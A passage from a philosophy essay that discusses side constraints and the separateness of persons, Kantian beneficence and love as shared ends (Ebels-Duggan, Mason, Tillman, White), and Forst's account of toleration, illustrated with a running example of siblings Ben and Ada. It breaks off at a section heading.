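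This seems to answer the charge that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable. Someone can weigh two things against each other and still think that neither can replace the other without loss. But a painting has no say in what happens to it, so the art lover overrules nobody. Ben could love his sister, feel her loss keenly and sell the radios anyway, but he would still have disregarded the fact that the decision was hers. Ada's authority over what is hers protects her, and one can recognise that she is a separate person without granting her that authority.

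Chappell and Meissner doubt that anyone has so much authority. They write that utilitarians who ask us to bear a cost reject only the idea that other people are unimportant to us because they are distinct from us. We can't reasonably demand a veto over every trade-off that goes against us, and if morality requires us to accept a cost, others may sometimes impose it on us while fully respecting us.

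The last step is doubtful. Suppose Ada is the only match for a cousin who needs bone marrow, and the procedure would leave her sore for two days. Refusing would be selfish and perhaps wrong, but most people would still think that the doctors may not sedate her and take the marrow. A person can have a duty to do something without others being permitted to use her for it if she refuses.

Taxation is a better example for the utilitarian. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer point out that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help the poor already accepts imposing costs on some people for the benefit of others. Nozick rejected such taxes, comparing taking the fruits of someone's labour to taking her time. Rawls accepted them, and his principles require sacrifices from the wealthy. Someone who wants to allow the tax but forbid the taking of marrow can say that people have more authority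 over their bodies than over their incomes. That is plausible, but separateness can't explain it, since the taxpayer is as separate from everyone else as the marrow donor. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) makes the related criticism that Nozick slid from "to some extent" to "entirely". Perhaps we may not freely sacrifice some people for others, but showing that we may never do so requires a further argument.

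Compensation also shows that loss isn't the central issue. Suppose Ben sells the radios for enough money to help the strangers and leave Ada a cheque that makes her exactly as well off as before. She has made no sacrifice overall, so she can't complain that she gets nothing back. But she can still complain that nobody asked her, even if she accepts that the cheque is fair. Nozick allowed people to cross some boundaries without consent if they paid full compensation, though he seems right to admit that such a system uses persons as means.

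### Adding without using

Some philosophers take the separateness of persons to mean that we shouldn't add up different people's gains. In T. M. Scanlon's example, an electrician is in severe pain in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many viewers there are, because no single viewer has a complaint remotely as serious as his.

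Derek Parfit showed that this kind of principle can leave everyone it protects worse off than adding up the benefits would. Suppose we ought to give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute each. Now take a community of 1,051,201 people and face that choice once for each member. Always choosing the year gives everyone one more year, while always choosing the minutes gives everyone 1,051,200 more minutes, which is two years. Someone could still accept the principle for a one-off choice, but would then have to explain why the right answer changes when others face the same choice.

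Like utilitarians, prioritarians add up people's well-being, but they give more weight to the worse off. *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* argues that their view neglects the difference between one life and another in ways strikingly parallel to utilitarianism, even though the extra weight might seem to respect it.

A believer in side constraints doesn't need to take a position in this argument. She can let Ben add up the strangers' gains when he decides where to send his own money, and let the doctor count patients when she gives out the drug. She objects only to using such a sum to justify taking Ada's radios or the visitor's organs.

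### Respect without admiration

Ben can respect Ada's decision to restore radios even though he thinks it is a waste of her evenings. "Two Kinds of Respect" (Darwall, 1977), which Lingle summarises and criticises in *Rethinking Respect*, distinguishes two attitudes that we call respect. This distinction explains how everyone can be entitled to respect while some people deserve more of it than others. *Appraisal respect* is a high opinion of a person or her character. *Recognition respect* is a disposition to give something its proper weight in deciding what to do, as when we respect a law, a boundary or someone's decision.

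Ben can therefore have a low opinion of Ada's hobby and still respect her decision to pursue it, provided he treats the decision as hers. Conversely, a dealer might admire her soldering more than anyone else does and still cheat her out of her best radio. She deserves appraisal respect because she solders well, but her claim not to be cheated doesn't depend on her talent or on whether radios are worth restoring.

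Lingle objects that this doesn't explain why both attitudes count as respect. She also thinks that even the first kind takes more than a high opinion. Her character Stony admires Saint's virtues but doesn't care at all what Saint thinks of him, and it sounds wrong to say that he respects her. On Lingle's own account, respecting someone is fundamentally a matter of valuing her perspective and being inclined to take it up, and respectful treatment derives from that attitude. If she is right, a brother who leaves the radios alone without ever wondering what Ada sees in them treats her respectfully but lacks the attitude. Ada might well mind, but he has kept within the side constraints, because they govern conduct rather than attitudes.

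### What friends do

The American philosophers Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), and Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argue that valuing something often doesn't mean wanting there to be as much of it as possible. If it always did, limits on what may be done to people would look strange.

Scanlon's main example is friendship. People who value it see reasons to be loyal to their friends, to care about their interests and to spend time with them. They may also see some reason to help friendships come about, but that is less central. Suppose Ada could entertain three lonely guests at a party by telling them her friend Femi's most embarrassing secret, and that the three would become firm friends over it. Femi would never speak to her again, so the world would lose one friendship and gain three, one between each pair of guests. If Ada told the secret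 for that reason, we would say that she didn't understand friendship, rather than that she valued it unusually highly.

Anderson generalises the point by arguing that different things call for different responses, such as love, respect, admiration or mere use, and that our actions should express the fitting response. We care about outcomes mostly because we already care about the people and things involved in them. Ada wants Femi's operation to go well because she loves Femi, not because she wants the world to contain more successful operations. This fits Kant's claim that persons are ends that already exist, not ends to be produced.

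The essay *Deontology* makes a similar argument about parents. If parental care were simply a good to promote, a mother should neglect her own children whenever that would lead to more parental care overall. Consequentialists can answer with Peter Railton's *sophisticated consequentialist*, who is committed to living in whatever way does the most good but doesn't calculate the consequences of every choice, because people who do that make poor parents and friends. He may even cultivate a character that sometimes leads him to do less good than he could, if people with that character do more good over a lifetime, and so he would keep Femi's secret.

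That explains the behaviour, but Femi might be dismayed to learn why he was safe. Ada would be loyal to him because loyal people do more good, and she would have no reason to be loyal if they didn't. Scanlon and Anderson give the more natural account, in which her reason for being loyal is Femi himself.

Friendship shows that a person can refuse to maximise something she values without being confused, which is what a defender of side constraints needs in order to say the same about respect. Producing more or less of something can still be the right response to it. The right response to pain is usually to reduce it, and Scanlon agrees that we have reason to prevent pain wherever it occurs. Loyalty also has limits, since Ada should surely tell the secret if that would save a guest's life.

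### Respect as one part of morality

Some philosophers divide morality in two because pain and authority seem to call for different responses. *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen, 2025) describes a distinction that Warren Quinn drew in 1984. Quinn's *morality of humanity*, in the sense of being humane, concerns promoting others' welfare. His *morality of respect* consists of constraints that come from recognising rational agents' authority to direct their own lives, even unwisely. The two are compatible, and Ada falls under both. A horse plausibly falls under only the first, so we should spare it pain, but we don't wrong it by choosing its stable.

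Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, divides morality into three parts. The *morality of concern* covers our responses to other people's welfare. The *morality of respect* covers our responses to them as agents with their own projects, and includes letting them turn down help they need, pursue misguided projects and refuse to serve other people's welfare. The *morality of cooperation* covers what we owe to partners in a joint project. If Ben and Ada agree to run a flea market stall together and he stays in bed, he has let her down, even if he doesn't harm her welfare or interfere with anything she does on her own.

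Dividing morality in this way explains why the strangers' needs can give Ben a strong reason to send his own money but don't permit him to send Ada's. This explanation doesn't prove that the divisions are basic, and Cullity leaves that question open. Utilitarians try to derive respect and cooperation from concern, while Kantians try to derive everything from respect.

A morality of limits also doesn't necessarily leave people freer than a morality of maximising. Cullity starts from the modest principle that I should accept a trivial restriction on my freedom if it would spare someone else a severe one. This rules out deafening music at night, which seems fair. But exhaust fumes keep some very sensitive people indoors, and crowded streets keep people who can't bear crowds at home. The principle requires me to give up a little in each such case, and the total soon becomes enormous. The usual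 liberal formula, the greatest liberty for each that is compatible with the same for everyone, doesn't help, because the people with the least liberty would gain most if the rest of us stayed at home. Cullity thinks the problem has a solution, but it isn't enough to say that respect only requires us to leave each other alone.

### One life against a million

Respecting limits can also mean letting people die. Suppose that killing one innocent person without her consent is the only way to save a million from a nuclear explosion. Kant's prohibition on using people merely as means was absolute, and Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill the innocent. An absolutist can say that whoever planted the bomb will be responsible for the million deaths. But that reply isn't available if the explosion would be an accident, and the million die in either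 case. *Whatever the Consequences* argues that people who accept such a principle haven't seen what it implies in concrete cases.

Many who believe in constraints therefore hold a threshold view, which permits breaking a constraint when respecting it would be catastrophic. Nozick mentioned a possible exception for "catastrophic moral horror" in a footnote but didn't pursue it. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives for each person killed. The surgeon still may not kill the visitor to save five patients, or even 500, but someone may kill one person to save the million. The reason against killing her is as strong as ever, but stronger reasons outweigh it. The view therefore differs from utilitarianism even above the threshold, since a defender can say that the victim has a genuine complaint and that her family has a claim to compensation.

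The obvious objection is that the number is arbitrary. It is hard to believe that killing someone is a grave wrong when it saves 1,000 people but permissible when it saves 1,001. The defender can answer that the boundary is vague, like the boundary between a hill and a mountain, but that there are still clear cases on either side.

A deeper objection is that thresholds bring back the weighing that separateness was supposed to rule out. Nozick wrote that "no moral balancing act can take place among us". If that were literally true, a million lives could not outweigh one any more than five could. A threshold view has to give up this claim, but it can keep the weaker claim that a person's authority over her own life counts for much more than an equal amount of other people's welfare. The weaker claim seems better anyway, because few people who would forbid the transplant do so because they think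 five deaths are no worse than one.

Absolutists also have to set a threshold. Surgeons take organs from donors they believe are dead, and very occasionally they are wrong. Even if no number of lives could justify taking a living person's heart, the absolutist has to say how sure a surgeon must be that the donor has died. Requiring complete certainty would end heart transplants, and any lower level of certainty is as hard to defend as a threshold of 1,000 lives.

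## The case for sharing other people's ends

Ben could obey every side constraint by doing nothing. He would lie to nobody, steal nothing and leave Ada's radios alone. In the *Groundwork*, Kant granted that the human race could survive if people merely stayed out of one another's way, but he thought they would then only be avoiding conflict with the humanity in others. Someone who treats Ada as an end must also take up her ends, as far as possible.

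Preference utilitarians and people who care only about Ada's welfare may also want Ben to help. Kant and some recent philosophers of love think both have the wrong reason, and that Ben should look for the valve because the radio is Ada's project.

### What counts as helping

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant argued that everyone has a duty to pursue their own perfection and other people's happiness, but not their own happiness or other people's perfection. People already want their own happiness, so they don't need a duty to want it. Nor can anyone perfect another adult, because a person's perfection consists in setting their own ends by their own idea of duty. Others can help them improve, but they have to take charge of it themselves. Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, read Kant's position as a rejection of moralistic paternalism.

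Kant treated happiness similarly. He wrote of any sane adult that "I can benefit him only in accordance with his concepts of happiness". So if Ben forces viola lessons on Ada, Kant would say that Ben has done her no good, rather than that he has done her good but shown her some disrespect.

Ada decides what would count as helping her, but she has less power over Ben than it might seem, because he decides which help to give. He must not adopt immoral ends, and Kant allowed him to refuse her things that she thinks will make her happy but he doesn't, unless she has a right to them. Baron and Fahmy add that he may choose from among her ends the ones he expects to make her happy.

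Baron and Fahmy defend a broad reading of Kant's account of beneficence, on which even help with a rare valve counts. Kant described beneficence as helping people "in need", but he also defined it, without restricting it to emergencies, as making other people's happiness one's end. He thought of happiness as highly individual, made up of a person's own commitments and pastimes, and people need help with most of the things they set out to do.

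Kant also thought that making someone feel indebted humbles her, so a benefactor should act as though she honoured him by accepting his help or, better still, help in secret. He suspected that rich people mostly owe their ability to give to unjust government. If so, much of their giving may not be generosity. Secret help would spare Ada's pride, but a brother who gave her valves in secret would hardly have joined in what she was doing.

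### Scobie and Louise

In "Against Beneficence" (2008), Kyla Ebels-Duggan criticises the idea that loving someone means wanting what is good for her and acting to bring it about. She calls this the benefactor view and finds it in the work of the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who modelled love on parents' love for their children.

Her example of a benefactor is Scobie, a colonial police officer in Graham Greene's novel *The Heart of the Matter*. Scobie feels responsible for the happiness of his wife, Louise. He tells her comforting lies, and when she longs to leave for South Africa, he borrows the money for her passage from a trader he ought to avoid. He works hard for her and asks for little in return, but he pities her, and her only part in the arrangement is to be made happy. Although he gives Louise what she asked for, he goes wrong by treating her wish as a sign of how she feels,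 like the parent who consults a toddler about broccoli, when he should treat it as a decision that concerns them both.

Ebels-Duggan thinks that people who love each other should share ends instead, and she proposes two norms for doing so. Tillman (2025) examines both in *Love and Other Emotions Across Time*. Under the norm of *selection authority*, your partner's choice of a permissible project gives you a reason to pursue it with her rather than work on some other worthwhile project. There are far more good projects than anyone has time for, and her choice singles one out. If Ada gave up radios for beekeeping, Ben would lose his reason to help with radios and gain one to help with bees.

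Under the norm of *judgement authority*, you treat someone's choice to do something as evidence that it is worth doing. Ben may not see what is good about old radios, but he should start by assuming that Ada has seen something he hasn't.

Other considerations can defeat both norms. If Ada started forging antiques, Ebels-Duggan would say either that Ben had no reason to help or that his reason not to take part would always outweigh any reason to help. If he considered one of her projects carefully and still thought it a mistake, love would not require him to pretend otherwise.

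### "She wanted to go"

The philosopher Michelle Mason replies to Ebels-Duggan with Henry James's novella *Daisy Miller*. Daisy, a young American in Rome, wants to see the Colosseum by moonlight, in a season when visitors risk catching malaria there. Her admirer Giovanelli takes her, and she falls ill and dies. When another admirer demands to know why he took her, Giovanelli says he had no fear for himself and she wanted to go. He seems to have followed both norms, since he joined in the outing Daisy chose and presumed that she had chosen well. But few people would call him a model of love.

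Ebels-Duggan has a fair answer, since a known risk of malaria is the sort of thing that defeats a presumption. Daisy was reckless, but she presumably wanted to stay alive, and someone who shared all her ends would have reminded her of that one. This answer works less well for Darwall's depressed man, who knows that an evening with friends would do him good but doesn't care. He has no such end for his brother to share, but a loving brother would still visit him.

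White reports in *Love First* that Ebels-Duggan thinks a loved one's well-being gives us no reasons at all. White leaves that claim open because an account of love doesn't need it. This seems wise, since one can agree that Scobie fails Louise and still let Daisy's health count as a reason, provided that Giovanelli doesn't deceive her or lock her in. Kant allows us to refuse people things, so Giovanelli could have declined to take Daisy, and she would have remained free to go with somebody else.

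Mason proposes instead that people who love each other hold some goods jointly. When a good belongs to both Daisy and Giovanelli, neither his view of what is good for her nor her own wish settles what they should do. If Ada and Ben run a flea market stall together, Ben can argue against buying a van for it without meddling in Ada's affairs, because the stall is his too. Similarly, if Daisy's safety were a good she and Giovanelli shared, he could object to the outing on his own behalf as well as hers.

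White makes a related observation that a woman may interfere in her wife's life in ways that would be wrong after a bitter divorce, even if she still loved her. The permission therefore comes from the relationship, not the love. Joint goods account well for the stall and for much of a marriage, but most of what people care about is more like Ada's radios, which she doesn't hold in common with anyone. Mason's proposal doesn't cover what Ben owes to ends that are hers alone.

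### Poker and protests

Sharing is hardest when the other person's project seems worthless. Ebels-Duggan imagines someone who falls in love with a birdwatcher and can't see the point of birds. This hardly matters if the birdwatcher is a dabbler. But if she does it for a living, her partner will probably end up humouring her, like an adult who joins in a child's game. The relationship may suffer, because so much of it consists in pursuing ends together. Ebels-Duggan accepts that lovers may think each other wrong about particular things, but she thinks a couple who see *all* of each other's pursuits this way fall short of the ideal of love.

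Tillman disagrees and gives the example of Puck and Sasha. Puck has spent years organising small political protests, which Sasha considers such a waste of time that she is reluctant even to drive him to them. She wants to make money playing professional poker, and he thinks her career helps sustain an unfair class system. Neither presumes the other has chosen well. But they share ends that are internal to the relationship, such as staying together and leaving each other free. They disagree only about ends that each would have had without the relationship.

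Tillman calls this ideal *intimate independence*. Each partner understands what the other's commitments mean in the other's life, and feels close to the other without endorsing them. Indifference is not enough, because a man who thinks his partner can do as she likes since it has nothing to do with him recognises her independence but doesn't appreciate who she is. Tillman also cites the long marriage of James Carville and Mary Matalin, political consultants who work for opposite American parties. Their marriage shows that love can survive a deep disagreement about values, although they also have a lot in common, since both have devoted their lives to politics.

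Tillman seems right about judgement authority. After ten years with Puck, Sasha has plenty of evidence about his protests, and it would be strange to ask her to presume each time that the protest must have some point. Selection authority is harder to give up. Suppose that Puck's car breaks down on the way to a protest and Sasha drives past with an empty seat. If she didn't stop because she thought the protest was pointless, most of us would think less of her as a partner. He wanted to get there, and that gave her some reason to stop. Ebels-Duggan claimed only that such reasons exist, and they can still be outweighed.

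Melissa Fahmy's distinction between sharing an end *with* someone and sharing *in* someone's end also helps. Ben can sincerely want Ada to succeed in restoring radios, rather than just humour her, without coming to want restored radios for their own sake. Even Rawls's mathematician, who counts blades of grass, might reasonably expect her husband to hold the other end of the string for an afternoon, though not to give up his career for it.

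### When both cannot succeed

Sometimes one person's success is another's failure. In the film *Adam's Rib*, which Tillman discusses, a lawyer prosecutes a woman who tried to shoot her unfaithful husband, and his wife defends her. If each simply adopted the other's end, he would work for an acquittal and she for a conviction, and they would be as opposed as before. If Ben and Ada did the same with the spare room in the house they inherited, Ben would insist on her workshop and Ada on his piano.

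So sharing can't mean swapping, and each of them must keep an end of their own while also giving weight to the other's. Sharing doesn't determine how much weight, but it does affect what each can wish for. The lawyer in the film can try to win and still be glad that his wife argues her side well, as he eventually admits she did. Someone who merely kept within side constraints would have no reason to be glad.

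### Strangers

Ben has one sister, but forty strangers also have projects of their own, as do billions of other people. Selection authority is meant to single out some worthwhile projects from the rest, and it couldn't do that if everyone's choices gave Ben a reason to join in. Ebels-Duggan's norms therefore suit friends and lovers better than they suit people in general.

Kant's duty covers strangers, and it is manageable only because it is a wide duty. He wrote that the moral law can't specify precisely how someone should pursue an obligatory end, or how much to do for it. Many readers conclude that Ben need only do a modest amount. Baron and Fahmy point out that a reader who stresses "precisely" could still take Kant to be asking for a great deal. On either reading, the duty doesn't settle whether Ben should spend his Saturday on Ada's valve or on a stranger's well, but if he helps the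 stranger, he should help with something the stranger wants.

Saunders-Hastings (2019), in *Benevolent Giving and the Problem of Paternalism*, argues that charity can be objectionably paternalistic when donors act as if they were entitled to pursue their own conception of the good as far as they can. If Ben paid for a music school in a village that had asked for a road, he might help the villagers, but he would also be deciding for them how their village should develop. Saunders-Hastings bases the objection on the value of social and political relations among autonomous people, and adds that even someone who cares only about welfare should count the good that such relations do.

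Asking people what they want doesn't always solve the problem. Rivera (2011), in *Harmful Beneficence*, argues that a benefactor who concentrates on satisfying a dependent person's chosen ends can damage her ability to choose freely from her own values. For example, a student whose uncle pays for whatever she wants may learn to want the things he is willing to fund. Although he has promoted every end she reports, she may have fewer ends that are really her own.

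Stern and Watts think the fear of paternalism has driven philosophers too far from the ordinary idea that love seeks the other person's good. Velleman wrote that a lover who was all urges to care and please would be "an interfering, ingratiating nightmare". Stern and Watts answer him with two Danish thinkers, Søren Kierkegaard and K. E. Løgstrup, who began from the fact that people depend on one another. Løgstrup thought we hold something of a person's life in our hands whenever we deal with them, even if only a passing mood, and that we must use this power for their good. The Good Samaritan, for example, tends the wounded man without first asking about his projects.

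This is surely the right way to treat a man lying half dead by the road. But suppose he wakes up and insists on travelling to Jericho before he is fit to walk. Løgstrup demands that we care for him in the way that best serves him, but we can't tell from that alone whose judgement of what serves him best we should follow. Kierkegaard's answer to the worry about interference relies on each person's need for God, so a secular reader can't adopt it as it stands.

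### Deriving respect from love

White accepts that nobody can take up everyone's ends, but argues that love still explains what we owe to strangers. In White's example, Jack Miller buys toys for all the children at a family reunion, including some he has never met. White concludes that Jack loves the Millers in general, whoever they may be, and rejects three other explanations. Jack isn't devoted to the family as an institution, like a patriarch who guards its name and despises most of its members. He can't love each child individually, because he isn't sure how many there are. He isn't merely preparing to love them either, since he might post the toys while dying, knowing that he would never meet them. White argues that love for all human beings would take the same form as Jack's love for the Millers.

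White then derives respect from love in roughly these steps:

1. Loving someone well rules out overriding his choices for his own good. If your friend's boyfriend is bad for him, you may say so, but it would be unloving to break them up with an invented story about infidelity.
2. Loving two people well rules out treating a harm to one as made good by a somewhat larger benefit to the other. Suppose that Sophie steals medicine from her friend Jan because her friend Eva would gain more from it. Jan has reason to feel unloved. So does Eva, because Sophie would have robbed her if the benefits had been the other way round.
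3. Love for people in general differs from love for one person only in its object. Its object is many separate people, not one large thing that they make up, so it includes the same limits on paternalism and aggregation.
4. Each person's humanity gives us some reason to love them, but loving everyone fully would take over our lives. A mother whose son is fighting leukaemia has little left for her friends, and someone who loved all human beings would always have somebody in that condition to attend to.
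5. We should therefore keep as much of this love as leaves room for family and friends. It takes almost no room to refrain from lying, stealing and coercing, so we owe that to everyone all the time. Helping takes up room, so we owe only some of it.
6. Limits that always hold, together with a duty to give some help, are what philosophers usually mean by an ethics of respect.

Velleman called respect and love the required minimum and the optional maximum response to the same value. White adds that love explains respect, so that respect, including Darwall's recognition respect, is the least anyone can do toward loving everybody. This would explain why people who have done all that morality requires may still feel they have fallen short. It would also explain why Ada can expect her brother to come to the flea market, while a stranger can expect only honesty and a share of his help.

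The third step is the most doubtful. White allows that Jack might well give a headache pill to five Millers rather than to one, so loving separate people doesn't stop him from counting them. Something else must stop him from stealing one child's toy because another child would enjoy it more. The natural explanation is that the toy belongs to the first child and taking it would wrong her. But then the theft is unloving because it is disrespectful, and White needs it to be disrespectful because it is unloving. White also admits that a prior belief in limits on aggregation is part of the reason for rejecting love for humanity as a single group, and that a consequentialist could object at that point.

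The fifth step also needs more support, because part of an ideal isn't always the next best thing to the whole. If one drug is dangerous without another, a patient who can't take both may be better off with neither. Leaving people to their own choices might be similar. When Ben leaves Ada to hers, he also argues with her, worries about her and stays around in case things go wrong, while a stranger does none of this.

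In one way we owe strangers more restraint than we owe the people we love. Ben may nag Ada about her eyesight, but a man at the next stall may not. White would say that Ben's relationship with Ada permits the nagging. That is plausible, but then the restraint respect requires depends on people's relationships as well as on love.

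## The case for toleration

Ben doesn't love the man at the next stall and may not be able to share his ends. Suppose the man spends his Saturdays handing out leaflets for a religion that Ben thinks is false and harmful. The market's manager would probably move him if Ben complained, but Ben decides to let him carry on. Defenders of toleration think this is often the most we can ask of people who disagree deeply.

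### Crosses on classroom walls

In *Toleration and Democracy*, the philosopher Rainer Forst (2014) identifies three components of toleration. The *objection component* is a judgement that a belief or practice is wrong. The *acceptance component* consists of reasons for putting up with it anyway, which outweigh the objection without removing it. The *rejection component* consists of reasons for refusing to put up with some things, which set the limits of toleration.

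One of Forst's examples is a dispute that divided Germany in the summer of 1995. Bavaria required a cross in every classroom of its state elementary schools. Some parents who didn't share the faith objected, and the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in their favour. Each side accused the other of intolerance.

A Catholic mother at one of these schools might think the non-Christian parents are wrong about God and are depriving their children of something vital. She might still accept that nobody may baptise those children against their parents' wishes, perhaps because she thinks faith must be free, or because she wants peace at the school. But she wouldn't tolerate parents refusing a child a blood transfusion. A non-Christian father might think her religion is superstition and accept her children wearing crosses, but object to a legally required cross on the wall.

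Both parents are tolerant, but they still disagree about the wall. Forst's *Toleration*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls toleration a "normatively dependent concept", meaning that it has no value of its own and that whether it is good depends on people's reasons for objecting, accepting and rejecting. The entry adds that a minority without the power to suppress anything can be tolerant, as long as it wouldn't use such power if it had it.

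### Four conceptions

Forst distinguishes four conceptions of toleration, which often compete within the same society. Under the *permission conception*, an authority or majority lets a minority live in its own way as long as the minority accepts its inferior position. The Edict of Nantes (1598) gave French Protestants this kind of toleration. Under the *coexistence conception*, groups of roughly equal strength leave each other alone because fighting would leave them worse off, as in the Peace of Augsburg (1555). Such a truce, or modus vivendi, may not last if the balance of power changes.

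Under the *respect conception*, people see each other as equals and accept that one group's faith or way of life can't be the basis of rules for everyone. Under the *esteem conception*, they also find something valuable in each other's beliefs, though they still think their own are better.

Ben tolerates Ada's radios in a garage that he owns, so he is giving her permission, which he could withdraw tomorrow. If they each owned half of the garage and she put up with his piano in return, they might merely be coexisting. Their toleration would fit the respect conception if each thought the other was entitled to half the space, whatever it was used for. If Ben came to admire the patience that soldering takes, he would also have some esteem for the hobby.

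In the Bavarian dispute, defenders of the cross relied on the permission conception. They granted that the school mustn't try to convert anyone, but they expected the minority to accept the majority's symbol on the wall. Forst thinks respect rules this out, because the school belongs equally to all citizens.

Respect comes in two versions. *Formal equality* keeps religion out of public institutions, as the French authorities did when they excluded headscarves from state schools. *Qualitative equality* takes into account that such a rule is harder to follow for people whose religion requires visible signs of faith. Forst prefers the qualitative version, so he would let a Muslim teacher wear her headscarf even though the school is not allowed to hang up a cross. This is consistent because the headscarf expresses the teacher's own faith, while the cross would signal that the state supports a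 particular religion.

### Reasons that others could accept

Christian writers long argued for toleration on the ground that God wants sincere faith and force cannot produce it. Augustine held this view at first but abandoned it during the conflict with the Donatists, a breakaway church in North Africa. He knew of former Donatists who were forced back into the Catholic Church and now believed sincerely, because fear had made them listen. If he was right, the argument fails even if God does want sincere faith. Arguments from the value of autonomy, such as Joseph Raz's, face a related worry, because some people may live well in a tradition they never chose.

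Forst instead develops an idea from the French philosopher Pierre Bayle, who answered Augustine in 1686. He argues that anyone who wants to impose a rule on other people must justify it to them with reasons that are reciprocal and general. Reciprocity means that the Catholic mother may not claim something for herself that she would deny to others, or assume that others share her values or her view of the highest truths. Generality means that everyone affected must be able to accept the reasons.

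A Christian mother might want the cross to stay in her children's classroom. If she argues that Christ died for everyone's sins, she is relying on a claim that the other parents don't accept. If she argues that most families want it, she has to ask whether a Muslim majority could put up its own symbol there. A rule against hitting classmates is easy to justify, since parents of any faith have reason to want it.

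Forst also argues that reason alone can neither prove nor refute a religious faith, so people can reject one without being unreasonable. The mother can remain certain that she is right and still recognise that her reasons, though good enough for her to live by, don't entitle her to impose the cross on everyone else.

She might reply that a bare wall imposes the father's view on her. This seems wrong, because the secular equivalent of a cross would be a notice saying that there is no God, and Forst's test would forbid that too.

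A more serious objection is that Forst's principle is not neutral. Someone who claims to know the true faith will deny that others can reasonably reject it, and may think that only people with the truth are entitled to use force. Forst has no neutral way to refute this person. That may not matter much, since moral arguments rarely convince everyone they apply to, but it means his case for toleration rests on a prior commitment to treating people as equals.

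The test is also less helpful when people disagree about who is owed a justification. Opponents of abortion usually count the fetus among those affected, and many defenders don't, so each side can sincerely claim to offer reasons that everyone affected could accept.

### The right to do wrong

It can be consistent to believe that an act is morally wrong and that we should permit it, although this can seem paradoxical. The act's wrongness is a reason for the agent not to do it. Whether other people may stop the agent is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on their standing to interfere. John Stuart Mill argued that they may interfere only to prevent harm to others.

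The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defended this separation in "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981). One of his examples is a man who wins a lottery, spends everything on racehorses and champagne, and gives nothing to a desperately deserving charity. Waldron argues that the man acts badly but has a right to spend the money that way. Others must therefore not interfere, though they may still criticise him.

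Waldron argued that rights protect people's choices in areas that matter to who they are, such as politics, friendship and the use of their own money. People can choose wrongly in all these areas, but a right only to choose correctly would leave them no real choice. A right to choose only between morally neutral options would cover little more than which shirt to wear. Waldron's view also explains why doctors may not take Ada's bone marrow even if she is wrong to refuse it to her cousin.

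Consequentialists will object to this right, as they do to side constraints, because the money could do far more good at the charity. The right also needs boundaries. It doesn't protect a man who stole the lottery ticket, and it's unclear from Waldron's argument exactly which areas of life the right covers.

### The tolerant racist

A man might despise people of another race but leave them alone to avoid trouble. If toleration is a virtue and consists in restraining one's objections, he seems to have a lot of it, and he would become more virtuous if he hated them more and still did nothing.

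Forst replies that we should ask the man to give up his racism, not to be tolerant. For Forst, toleration requires an objection that doesn't rest on irrational prejudice or hatred, though not everybody has to share it. T. M. Scanlon took a similar view in "The Difficulty of Tolerance" (1996), treating toleration in such cases as a makeshift way of handling attitudes that we would be better off without but can't get rid of. The man's neighbours may still be very glad that he restrains himself from attacking people.

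It is harder to say which objections are prejudices. Some religious believers see their disapproval of gay relationships as a moral judgement, while many other people see it as no better than racism. Forst doesn't have to settle this to decide what the law should be. He thinks respect requires equal access to marriage whatever anyone thinks of gay relationships, because letting gay couples marry takes no rights away from anyone else.

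### Where toleration stops

The usual slogan, that we shouldn't tolerate the intolerant, is dangerous because people easily call their opponents intolerant. Locke, for example, wanted toleration for most Protestants but not for Catholics, whom he thought unwilling to accept religion's proper place in society, or atheists, whom he thought a threat to social order. The American literary theorist Stanley Fish drew from such cases the sweeping conclusion that if every limit is an arbitrary act of intolerance towards whoever falls outside it, toleration ends as soon as it begins.

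Forst thinks this argument confuses two meanings of "intolerance". A party that wants to abolish its opponents' basic rights denies that it owes them any justification. People who refuse to tolerate this are defending the equality that the party rejects. So Forst sets the limit at views and practices that violate people's basic rights or their claim to a justification. A party beyond the limit has no grounds to complain of intolerance if the state bans it, though the state may have practical reasons not to.

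People can misapply this limit, even though it is not arbitrary. Some Germans who wanted to ban headscarves for teachers called the headscarf itself a symbol of oppression. Forst replies that the state should fight coercion within families wherever it finds it, without assuming that every woman in a headscarf is a victim or a threat.

### Is toleration a stable virtue?

Bernard Williams argued in "Toleration: An Impossible Virtue?" (1996) that toleration seems both necessary and impossible. We need it when people find each other's way of life deeply unacceptable, but those people are the least able to provide it. If they stop minding so much, they have nothing left to tolerate, so a tolerant attitude seems possible only in a narrow range between hatred and indifference.

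Williams distinguished the practice of toleration from the virtue. Groups can practise toleration because they are evenly matched, tired of fighting or unsure of their own beliefs. To have the virtue, a person must think something is very wrong and still leave it alone because of a further value, such as other people's autonomy. Liberals hold that value, but the people who most need to be tolerant often don't. Williams suggested that toleration might be a value people need only temporarily.

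The history of Catholics and Protestants in Germany supports Williams up to a point. They went from war to truce, and most of them are now indifferent to each other's theology. But new disagreements keep appearing, so toleration could always be necessary, even if it is temporary in each dispute. Toleration can also last longer than his argument suggests. Many vegetarians think it is seriously wrong to kill animals for food, yet have eaten for decades with friends who order steak, without coming to hate those friends or ceasing to care about the animals.

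Scanlon asked what a tolerant person gives up and what he gets in return. The father at the Bavarian school gives up little by letting Christians pray at home. But tolerating them as equals means accepting that they have as much right as he does to shape the society they share. They will teach, campaign and stand for office, and his children may grow up in a more religious town than he would like. Scanlon, who wasn't religious, said he feared the social predominance of religion as well as its legal enforcement.

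In return, the father gets a better relationship with the people around him. Any society will contain people who disagree about how to live, and they can argue without being enemies if they accept each other as equal members. Otherwise, each of them is permanently at odds with a large part of their own society.

Scanlon explains why someone might find toleration worthwhile despite its risks, but not everyone will. A parent who believes that her children's souls are at stake may think friendly relations with her neighbours don't justify the risk. To persuade her, we would need an argument that she owes her neighbours toleration whether or not she gains from it, and Forst offers one.

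### "To tolerate means to insult"

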